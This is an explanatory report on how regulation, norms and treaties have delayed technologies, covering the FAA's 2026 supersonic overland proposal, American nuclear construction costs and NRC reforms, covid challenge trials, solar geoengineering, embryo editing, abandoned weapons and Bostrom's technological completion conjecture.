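Nine years passed between NASA's measurements and the first order to repeal the ban. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to take the lead on rules for supersonic aircraft, but the agency's first step was to simplify applications for special authorizations. On June 6, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, which directed the FAA to repeal the overland ban and replace it with a noise standard. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline for repeal as December 3, 2025. The FAA missed that deadline and published its proposal seven months later, on July 2, 2026.

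Under the proposal, an aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 psf, about a tenth of the average in the mildest period of the Oklahoma City tests. The operator would first have to show the FAA, through measurements or modeling, that it could stay within the limit. After that, it would not need permission for individual flights or areas.

The FAA still does not know how strong a boom people will tolerate. It based its proposed limit of 0.11 psf on NASA's Mach cutoff flights and a 1980 study of faint, indirect booms from Concordes off New England. At or below that level, it found only a low rumble, similar to background street noise, and indirect booms that people did not hear. The proposal allows almost no boom, so it avoids the question of what people will tolerate, which the FAA could not answer in 1973 either.

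Some specialists doubt that pressure is the right thing to limit. William Crossley, an aeronautics professor at Purdue University, told Aerospace America that a "simple pressure level is not sufficient to determine how annoying" the flights will be. He suggested a limit in decibels, perhaps adjusted for the frequencies human ears are most sensitive to. Victor Sparrow, an acoustics professor at Pennsylvania State University, answered that the limit is probably strict enough to protect the public until there is better data.

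Crossley's objection resembles the FAA's criticism of industry in 1973, when the agency wanted evidence that overpressure was a proper measure of annoyance. Pressure on the ground is still a proxy for annoyance, although a much closer one than speed. At 0.11 psf the difference between overpressure and annoyance may not matter much, because the boom is so weak. It would matter more if the FAA later raised the limit to allow aircraft like the X-59. The proposal also exempts focus booms, which are louder than ordinary ones and occur when an aircraft accelerates past Mach 1 or turns sharply. The FAA justifies the exemption by saying that focus booms are brief, affect small areas, and can be managed through flight planning.

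The new limit would also be harder to enforce. Pilots still have no cockpit instrument that shows the strength of a boom, so the operator would have to forecast the weather along the route, calculate the highest speed that keeps the boom off the ground, and keep the aircraft below that speed. The FAA has not decided whether operators must submit details of their weather data and models. It is also considering whether to review only the method an operator uses to demonstrate compliance, and not how the operator would comply on ordinary flights.

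The change has met little resistance in Congress. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by voice vote on March 24, 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) shows no member speaking against it. The bill would give the FAA a year to allow supersonic flight wherever no boom reaches the ground. Its sponsor, Troy Nehls of Texas, wanted to ensure that "American companies, not foreign competitors, set the pace". A Senate committee approved a similar bill on July 22. As of August 2026, the full Senate had not passed it and the FAA had not issued a final rule. A lawsuit against the new standard would ordinarily have to wait for that rule.

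### What repeal would leave in place

No supersonic airliner is in service, and the FAA knows of only two manufacturers actively developing supersonic passenger aircraft. The agency does not expect any company to apply for certification of a new design on the basis of this proposal alone, because there is still no airport noise standard for supersonic aircraft. The FAA plans to propose one later in 2026, according to the office of Senator Budd (2026), a sponsor of the Senate bill. The House bill would require supersonic aircraft to meet the latest airport noise limits for subsonic aircraft, so designers would still have to trade engine quietness against speed.

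International rules will take longer. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, does not expect to finish a standard for quieter booms until 2031. The FAA forecasts modest effects from its own rule, assuming that no operator will apply in the first two years and that five will in the third. The only savings it could calculate come from less paperwork and total $2.4 million over five years.

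Even over American land, the proposal would replace one speed limit with another. The FAA expects the first operators to rely on Mach cutoff, which would raise the limit from Mach 1 to roughly Mach 1.15, compared with Concorde's cruising speed of about Mach 2. At that limit, a flight from Washington to Los Angeles would take at least three hours. Representative Dave Taylor of Ohio told the House to imagine making the trip in two hours, which would require an average of about Mach 1.7.

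An aircraft flying between New York and Los Angeles at Mach 1.15 the whole way would save about 70 minutes in each direction compared with today's airliners. That is about half the average saving in Rutherford and colleagues' estimate of the market without a ban, so passengers would have less reason to pay a higher fare.

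## How safety rules made nuclear power too expensive to build

No American utility started building a nuclear power plant in the thirty years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although regulators never banned new plants the way the FAA banned overland supersonic flight with a single rule. Utilities did finish many plants already under construction, and 94 reactors were still operating in March 2026, according to *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026).

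Part of the explanation is a *regulatory ratchet*, in which regulators add safety requirements over time and seldom remove any. Even if each requirement is reasonable, together they can push the costs in the deployment condition, C and R, above the value V, without anyone deciding that the country should stop building reactors.

### From a new rule to lost experience

The ratchet starts with a new requirement, often after an accident or a lawsuit. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had to give full effect to a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for two years while the commission rewrote its standards, according to *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay by Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975. *Can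 America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites a count showing that the number of regulatory guides from the two agencies, which describe acceptable ways to design and build a plant, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

Many of the changes applied to plants already under construction. The Calvert Cliffs ruling alone affected 88 reactors under construction or in permitting or licensing. A utility that had followed the old rules sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it, while its engineers revised the drawings and other crews waited. According to Pielke, plants finished in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s 150 to 200 months was normal for similar reactors.

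Delay is expensive because the utility has already borrowed much of the money and owes interest on it. If the utility spends evenly over T years at an interest rate of r, interest multiplies the cost of the plant by (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ rT. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus found in 2016 that the American plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost, before interest, 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The table applies those increases to an imaginary plant that would have cost $1 billion and taken five years, with interest at 10%.

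| | Before the accident | Caught mid-construction |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | 5 years | 11 years |
| Cost before interest | $1.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Interest | $0.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Total | $1.3 billion | $5.1 billion |

The total is almost four times as high, and interest's share of it has risen from 23% to 45%. Few utilities would order another plant at that price. Another reason not to order was that demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and some had canceled orders before the accident.

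When orders stop, the industry loses the ability to build reactors, because suppliers close or make something else and experienced workers retire. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only American reactors both started and finished this century, cost about $35 billion. Pielke summarizes an Energy Department report that attributed the cost to incomplete engineering at the start, late deliveries, components that failed tests at rates of 40 to 80%, and a workforce with no recent experience. Unit 4 cost less than Unit 3, so the builders learned from the first reactor, but they had no third one to build.

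### Studies of why costs rose

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus assembled the widest set of cost data. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, it covers 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58% of all those built in the world. They compared overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. American costs rose far more than any other country's, and South Korea's fell. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

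The timing of the cost increases alone doesn't show how much regulation contributed, because other things changed in those years too. The new rules evidently hurt some projects far more than others. St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, still took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Some other plants under construction then cost more than three times as much.

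In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) calculated a learning rate for 107 American plants. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. Official guidelines and forecasts assume rates between 1 and 10%, but the rate for these plants was −115%, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. At that rate, a plant would cost about ten times as much after three doublings, whereas a typical guideline rate of 6% predicts that it would cost 17% less.

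Capacity grew during the same years as the rules, so a negative learning rate does not mean that experience made builders worse. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four standard reactor designs that Americans had built in large numbers, which weakens the popular alternative explanation that American costs rose because every plant was different. In three of the four designs, the first plant was the cheapest. The plants around the reactors still differed, so the test is not conclusive.

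The researchers then compared 61 items in the cost of one type of plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These costs cover engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and similar support, rather than the materials, equipment and labor that go into the plant itself. Pielke presents the figure as evidence of the damage done by rule changes during construction. Those changes did contribute, but the 72% doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. The government database behind it listed new safety rules as one of several causes, along with owners' reactions to those rules, constantly changing designs, rigid quality checks and low morale, without estimating how much each contributed.

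Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated regulation's share of the rise in cost by studying one part of the plant, the airtight steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. Their model breaks the building's cost down into quantities, prices, wages and how much material a worker installs per hour. They calculated how much each contributed to the increase between 1976 and 2017, and used patents, journal papers and a survey of workers to trace the changes to broader causes. About 30% of the increase came from safety inspectors and procedures interfering with work on site. Roughly 40% came from other declines in workers' performance, such as time lost waiting for tools, and 30% from research and development.

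The 30% attributed to safety interference may underestimate regulation's effect. The research and development mainly produced a new design that can cool itself in an emergency without an operator, which required a steel shell five times as thick. Safety was one of the goals of that design, but its cost is counted under research. The rules may also have indirectly caused some of the decline in performance. However, the 30% is weak evidence about the plant as a whole, because the containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and the building has stricter safety requirements than most other parts.

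Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, took a different approach. They started with government cost models of two similar plants entering service in 1987. One represented the better projects of the time, at $1.46 billion and 72 months, and the other the median project, at $2.53 billion and 98 months. They then modeled who caused the difference, which came to $1.31 billion with interest:

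| Cause of the overrun | Share |
|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% |
| The regulator | 22.2% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% |

Redoing work accounted for nearly half of the overrun. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, lowering the subcontractors' assumed skill from fairly high to average raises their share from 26% to 38%. The comparison also leaves out any costs that the rules of 1987 added to both plants. The comparison is better evidence that management mattered, because the median plant cost 74% more than a good one built in the same period under the same regulator.

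### The dispute over regulation and cost

In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues criticized Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus for leaving out interest, which made up an average of 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. They also objected that a history of average costs does not show overruns on individual projects. In their own data on 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97% went over budget, and the average overrun was 117%, compared with 71% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for plants burning fuels such as coal and gas, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar.

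Their most damaging objection is to the South Korean data, which came privately from the utility that built the reactors, so nobody else could check it. The study also gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. Without South Korea, the case that nuclear costs can fall over decades is much weaker. Eash-Gates and colleagues also note that independently verified costs are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea.

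Nordhaus's later essay defends the study's account of the United States. He argues that costs jumped twice, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and after Three Mile Island, rather than rising steadily as rules accumulated. Both times, regulators had just rewritten their requirements. Reactors finished after the first set of changes took over two years longer and cost about 25% more. To journalists who point out that costs were rising before Three Mile Island, Nordhaus replies that regulation caused the first jump too. He concedes that inflation and a lack of standard designs contributed, and that utilities had little reason to control costs because they could pass them on to customers. He does not address the doubts about the Korean data.

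The objection about interest does not support the view that regulation was unimportant. Rules that delay construction also increase interest costs, so leaving interest out understates how much those rules raised the cost of building. The critique is more persuasive on the broader claim that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

France and South Korea also had safety regulators, but their builders could repeat a design. The French state utility built a series of 900-megawatt reactors in the late 1970s and early 1980s, most of them in 65 to 90 months, and costs rose only modestly within the series. Costs jumped when the utility moved to a more complex design. France's latest model has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and Nordhaus estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial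 reactor. South Korea settled on one design in 1984. According to its utility, the cost per kilowatt fell from about $3,500 for a reactor started in 1972 to $1,690 for two started in 1997, then rose to between $1,760 and $2,060 for the newest.

Neither country is a clean test of regulation, because in both, one state-owned utility ordered all the reactors and kept ordering them, which no American company could do. Still, their experience suggests that strict rules do less damage if they don't change while a plant is being built. Overall, the evidence suggests that regulation caused a large part of the rise in American costs, especially for plants under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, but probably not most of it.

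### Why regulators seldom remove a rule

A regulator is blamed for an accident, while hardly anyone blames it for a plant that nobody built. Suppose a new requirement costs utilities K and lowers the chance of an accident by p, and an accident would cost the public H. The requirement is worth having if

pH > K

The regulator has different costs and benefits. If B is the damage an accident would do to the agency and k is the cost to the agency of writing and enforcing the rule, it gains from the requirement if

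pB > k

The utilities' cost K does not appear in the second condition. If K is $3 billion, p is 1% and H is $100 billion, the requirement costs three times the $1 billion expected loss it prevents. The regulator may still want it, because k is small. Regulators have even less reason to remove an old rule, because utilities and their customers would get the savings, while the official who signed the change would be blamed if something went wrong. Lawsuits also give regulators a reason to add or keep rules. Nordhaus reports that after Calvert Cliffs, the Atomic Energy Commission revised its standards partly to protect its licensing decisions in court.

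The response to Three Mile Island fits this description. About two million people living within 50 miles received an average radiation dose one-sixth that of a chest X-ray, and Nordhaus cites long-term studies that found no detectable effect on their health. The NRC nonetheless temporarily stopped licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements. But the small dose is evidence that some earlier rules worked, because the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

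Regulators also have good reasons to require more safety than operators would choose. Gilbert and colleagues cite estimates of $259 billion for the Chernobyl accident and $166 billion for Fukushima, most of which the public paid. Governments cap what a reactor's owner must pay after an accident, which keeps the pL term in the condition for deployment artificially low. Safety rules make up for this by raising R.

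The American radiation standard known in the industry as ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable", can become stricter without a new rule. It requires operators to make "every reasonable effort" to keep exposure as far below the legal limits as practical. No dose is permanently low enough, because more protection becomes reasonable as protection gets cheaper. An operator may therefore have to spend the savings on reducing doses that were already within the limits. Most limits on deployment weaken as a technology improves, but one written like ALARA could keep pace.

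### National bans

Some countries banned nuclear power outright or voted to give it up. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country's last reactors closed in 1990. Voters rejected a government plan to build new ones in a second referendum in 2011, three months after Fukushima. Belgium passed a law in 2003 that prohibited new reactors and set closing dates for existing ones.

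A ban blocks a technology however valuable it is, while a utility can still build reactors under a ratchet if it can charge enough for the power. But a single vote can reverse a ban. Belgium's parliament repealed most of its phase-out in May 2025, and the Italian cabinet approved a bill that year to allow nuclear power again. A ratchet is harder to undo because its costs come from hundreds of requirements, and from the designs and working habits that grew up around them. Both lead to a loss of experience, so a country that repeals its ban also has to find people who can build reactors.

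Italy's ban also limited only what the country produced. Italians went on using nuclear electricity, which they imported from France.

### American reform from 2019 to 2026

Congress began easing U.S. nuclear regulation before the current administration did. A 2019 law told the NRC to write a licensing process suited to new kinds of reactor. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 aimed to speed up licensing and required the agency to revise its mission statement. The new version, from January 2025, covers both enabling nuclear technology and keeping it safe. This directly addresses the regulator's incentive, though a mission statement gives an official little protection from blame after an accident.

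President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide whether to approve a new reactor, a process that could previously take five years. The order also gave the agency until November 23, 2026, to finish a "wholesale revision" of its rules (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*).

The largest change so far, known as Part 53, came out of the 2019 law. The NRC's older rules assumed that reactors were cooled with ordinary water, so developers of other types had to apply for exemptions. Part 53 sets safety goals that any type of reactor can meet and lets developers complete licensing in stages. The NRC (2026) issued it in March, almost two years early, and called it the first new process for licensing reactors since 1989.

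The revision that the executive order required is behind schedule. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that NRC officials expected to meet the deadline. By May 20, the agency had finished 5 of 27 planned rules (NRC, 2026). In September, its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The table shows where the main rules stood at the deadline. Its dates for 2027 come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which gives the agency's plans as of September 1.

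| Rule | Status on November 23, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expiry dates for some outdated requirements | Final, January 2026 |
| Part 53 (under the 2019 law) | Final, March 2026 |
| Use of test data from government demonstration reactors | Final, October 2026 |
| Faster hearings when opponents challenge a license | Final, October 2026 |
| Fewer reviews by the NRC's independent safety committee | Issued, open to comment until December 17 |
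| Licensing of very small reactors | Expected January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | Expected February 2027 |
| Radiation protection, including ALARA | Expected February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Expected February 2027 |

The rules finished by the deadline dealt mostly with procedure. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), an NRC release from October 22, calls the rule on demonstration reactors the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The main requirements on plant design and radiation releases were still in force at the deadline. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) describes the plan to replace ALARA with fixed limits as particularly controversial.

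The White House now reviews the NRC's significant rules, which may be one cause of the delay. These reviews took an average of 70 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said of the same reviews in September that the president's orders had "compromised the political independence" of the agency. Nieh rejected this and said the NRC would take longer than 18 months on a reactor if safety required it.

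The licensing deadline may also save less money than it appears to. A utility waiting for its first permit has spent relatively little, and the worst American overruns came after construction had begun. Pielke recommends instead that Congress let the NRC change the design of a plant under construction only if the agency finds a substantial hazard.

### Demand from data centers and the pace of construction

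AI companies need a great deal of electricity, and demand from their data centers probably made the later reforms more urgent without having started them. In September 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if its owner restarted it. In the condition for deployment, data centers raise V. But there is little direct evidence that they changed the law. Murphy names them as one source of growing demand, alongside electric cars and cryptocurrency mining. The 2019 law came three years before ChatGPT, and many supporters of nuclear power want it because it emits little carbon.

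Little construction has followed the reforms. The NRC has issued permits for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming and for a 300-megawatt reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, plans to build at Oak Ridge. It has also approved the restart of a closed plant in Michigan. But Martucci counts only a handful of reactors under construction in the United States and reports that experts expect few if any to start running before 2030. The reforms have so far helped old reactors more than new ones. In the year after the executive order, the NRC extended the licenses of 18 existing reactors by 20 years, which keeps nearly 17,000 megawatts in service.

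The government wants 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, about four times today's capacity, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhaul* (Domínguez, Camacho and Allen, 2026). That would require building around 300 gigawatts in 24 years, or more than 40 reactors the size of the one at Oak Ridge every year. The Energy Department estimates that suppliers need orders for at least five to ten reactors of the same design before they will invest enough for costs to start falling. American developers are instead promoting several competing designs, and each still needs a customer willing to pay for the first and most expensive plant.

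## Technologies held back by norms, ethics and treaties

Supersonic airliners and American reactors were expensive as well as unpopular, so their history doesn't isolate the effect of norms and treaties. A better test is technologies that went unused even though they looked cheap relative to their benefits. Opposition to these technologies works mostly by raising pL in the condition for deployment, which is the penalty that a company, a scientist or a government expects for going ahead.

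### Human challenge trials for covid vaccines

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to some of a large group of volunteers, giving the others a placebo, and waiting for enough of them to catch the disease in daily life. In a human challenge trial, they infect the volunteers on purpose, so they need fewer people and much less time. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed replacing the last stage of covid vaccine testing with such trials, which they thought could save many months.

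Any company with a vaccine could have run a challenge trial if regulators and ethics boards had agreed. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* counts 38,659 volunteers from 166 countries who signed up with 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for these trials. In July 2020 the group sent the head of the US National Institutes of Health a letter signed by 177 people, including Nobel laureates, according to *United Kingdom Begins First COVID-19 Human Challenge Study*.

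Regulators judged the ethical problems of covid vaccine challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, too serious. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman pointed out in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs* that nobody yet had a clear idea of covid's death rate or risk factors, and asked whether it made sense to wait for a treatment that could rescue volunteers who became very ill. The research group AI Impacts argues in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that officials also had an incentive to refuse because, like nuclear regulators, they take the blame for harm and get little credit for benefits. A company that defied regulators and infected volunteers would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived.

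Estimates of the harm done by this caution differ widely. The same essay suggests that challenge trials might have brought vaccines more than a month earlier and saved "many thousands of lives". AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at 100,000 to 1 million lives and $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The higher range looks doubtful. Pfizer began its final-stage trial on July 27, 2020, and Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2, so the entire stage that a challenge trial would have replaced took 18 weeks. A challenge trial would also have taken some weeks. *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing* notes that some scientists doubted the time advantage because researchers would first have had to develop a strain of the virus for the trials. Manufacturers also could not make enough doses to meet demand for months after the first authorizations.

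British regulators approved a covid challenge study in February 2021, after several vaccines had passed ordinary trials, so the limit on covid challenge trials was a delay of about a year. Researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018. The norm forbids infecting people with something doctors can't reliably treat, and it relaxes as treatment improves. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes how hepatitis C trials became conceivable once drugs could cure 98 or 99% of some cases.

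The norm could still delay a vaccine for a new and untreatable virus, though perhaps not by much. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) mentions a target of 100 days for developing the next pandemic vaccine, which would leave little time to prepare a challenge trial.

### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Volcanoes also put reflective particles there. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by 0.2 to 0.6°C over the following year, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026).

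AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of solar geoengineering at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit* gives a higher cost, perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion, which is still tiny compared with the damage from climate change. Several governments could afford that. Salata Institute's *New paper* summarizes work by Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith on a plan to lower temperatures by 1°C by mid-century. The plan would need at least a hundred specialized aircraft. Ten countries could manage that, but only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition from others.

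Opponents stopped geoengineering long before any government had to decide whether to use it. Until 2006, a taboo among climate scientists kept research on it to one or two papers a year. Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult to carry out. Harvard researchers planned to release a little chalk from a balloon, but Indigenous and environmental groups opposed a test flight over Sweden. Mongabay's *Don't even study it* (2024) reports that the university closed the project in March 2024 without having flown the balloon. That May, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped an experiment that sprayed sea salt to brighten clouds, which it had learned about from *The New York Times*.

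AI Impacts describes circular reasoning in the opposition to geoengineering. Governments won't use geoengineering without evidence that it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that could provide that evidence, partly by arguing that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe.

The taboo is only part of the reason nobody has deployed solar geoengineering, because the technology is also far from ready. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades of research nobody knows whether the world could ever use it responsibly. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out three phases of research before any monitored cooling. They would cost between $370 million and $1.4 billion in total and take 10 to 22 years if they ran one after another. Models also predict shifts in rainfall, and temperatures would jump if a government suddenly stopped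 spraying while greenhouse gas levels were still high. AI Impacts considers these risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but its researchers are not surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering, since warming has not yet become very expensive. So far, restraint has mostly kept people from learning more about the technology.

In 2026 the limit on deploying solar geoengineering still holds. The start-up Make Sunsets has released sulfur dioxide from balloons since 2022, but in 2025 it reported only about 0.1 tons to American regulators, compared with roughly 15 million tons from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The limit on research is weakening. A British government agency is funding 26 projects between 2026 and 2029, including a few small outdoor experiments, and another start-up, Stardust, has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has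 raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In October more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, which *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes as a hesitant coming out for the field. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) warns that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage.

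Opponents have become more active too. About 500 experts and 2,000 civil society groups support a global agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Legislators in 29 American states introduced 70 bills against it or related technologies in their latest sessions, but only one passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana now have bans. Some supporters of these laws believe that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals, so evidence about the real technology may not change their minds. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* observes that experiments the public can see meet resistance while similar ones advance in less visible settings.

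### Heritable editing of human embryos

Heritable editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on to later generations. A fertility clinic with someone skilled in gene editing could attempt it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

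Law and professional norms deter nearly everyone else from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited it and none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

People have probably given up little through this restraint so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would help only the few who can't produce one. Editing can also miss some of an embryo's cells or cut DNA in the wrong place. *Differential Technology Development* similarly attributes the success of bans on human cloning to how few people wanted it. Bans on embryo editing would come under much more pressure if editing became safe and could give children traits that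 testing can't select.

The bans appear to be holding in 2026, and nobody has confirmed the birth of an edited child outside He Jiankui's experiment. But interest is growing. In 2025 several American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing, and one, Preventive, raised about $30 million.

### Weapons left unbuilt or abandoned

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has compiled a much longer list of delayed and abandoned technologies. In an online comment, he said it had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed further analysis. Weapons are prominent in the selection he published in Verfassungsblog. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to build a 10-gigaton version, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material to be scattered over an enemy. States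 abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered.

Some governments held back because they thought a weapon would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate one they had. Others dropped a program because of political instability or infighting among officials. Maas sees genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. Those cases show that such concerns can matter, but most of the list is evidence of other causes.

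Some of this restraint has also proved temporary. Maas counts nuclear-powered cruise missiles and Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small missile interceptors in orbit, among the weapons that the United States chose not to pursue. Russia announced in October 2025 that it had flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile for 14,000 kilometers. Earlier that year, President Trump ordered a missile defense that would include interceptors in orbit.

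Treaties have worked best when armies gave up little by complying. Governments agreed in 1977 to ban hostile uses of weather modification, after the United States had tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War. Sandberg notes that the method was unreliable and that useful weather weapons still don't exist. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people is more impressive, because production seemed imminent. The Red Cross called it the first time since 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before it was used in battle. States have largely complied, but they have shown little interest in such lasers and have developed others that dazzle soldiers or blind sensors. When a weapon was more tempting, a treaty sometimes only led states to work on it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

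### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is a general argument that restraint won't last. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg illustrates it with a mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s and that engineers had mostly built by 1991.

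The number of actors is the best reason to believe the conjecture. Suppose each actor able to break a limit has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With n actors, the chance that the limit survives for t years is 0.99^(nt). Over 50 years, that is 61% with one actor, 37% with two and 0.7% with ten. Sandberg similarly warns that large groups always contain outliers, and that somebody will sooner or later develop a dangerous technology if it is cheap and easy to hide. He finds that none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

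But the conjecture sets no time limit. Babbage's machine took about 170 years, although Sandberg thinks engineers could probably have built it with the precision available in Babbage's own time. Because it allows for delays that long, the conjecture can't be used to predict whether a limit will hold for the next thirty years. It also covers only what people are able to do, not how widely they do it. Concorde satisfied it for supersonic passenger flight, but more than 99% of passengers still flew subsonic.

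Another objection is that progress depends on use, so a limit on deployment can keep a technology expensive and hard to trust, as it did with nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that regulation can prevent innovation more easily than it can stop a finished technology from spreading. Countries that ignore international rules typically don't attract innovators, but they can copy a design once it exists. On this view, the independent 1% chances in the calculation are too pessimistic before anyone has demonstrated a technology, but more realistic afterward.

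### What lists of restraint can prove

Grace argues that societies often slow valuable technologies for safety, citing a similar list that includes medical research, genetics, recreational drugs and geoengineering. She thinks people concerned about AI give up on slowing it too easily, treating coordination as too hard to attempt even as developers pursue extraordinarily ambitious goals.

The lists refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and valuable. They can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people did use. Maas thinks his survey undercounts restraint because people forget weapons that were planned but never built, and when they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked.

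Sometimes that assumption is correct, and the error is to credit culture with holding back a technology that had technical problems. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to culture, since buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring. One critic found this deeply implausible and blamed the batteries, whose average energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that the two explanations are hard to separate, because electric cars seemed feminine partly because they had a short range and didn't need to be cranked by hand. Even so, the decline of a car with a poor battery is weak evidence that culture can hold back a good car. Sandberg raises another problem, which is that the facts of old cases can be disputed. Historians disagree about whether the Ottoman Empire's supposed 300-year ban on printing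 was ever comprehensive.

Few of the cases clearly meet all three conditions for a limit that held.

| Case | Demonstrated? | Wanted by someone able to use it? | Unused for decades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid challenge trials | Yes, with other diseases | Unclear | No, about a year |
| Solar geoengineering | Only by volcanoes and in models | No government has committed to it | Yes |
| Embryo editing | Once, with poor safety | By a few | No, first births in 2018 |
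| Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Weather weapons | No, cloud seeding was unreliable | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes, before the ban | Largely, since 1995 |

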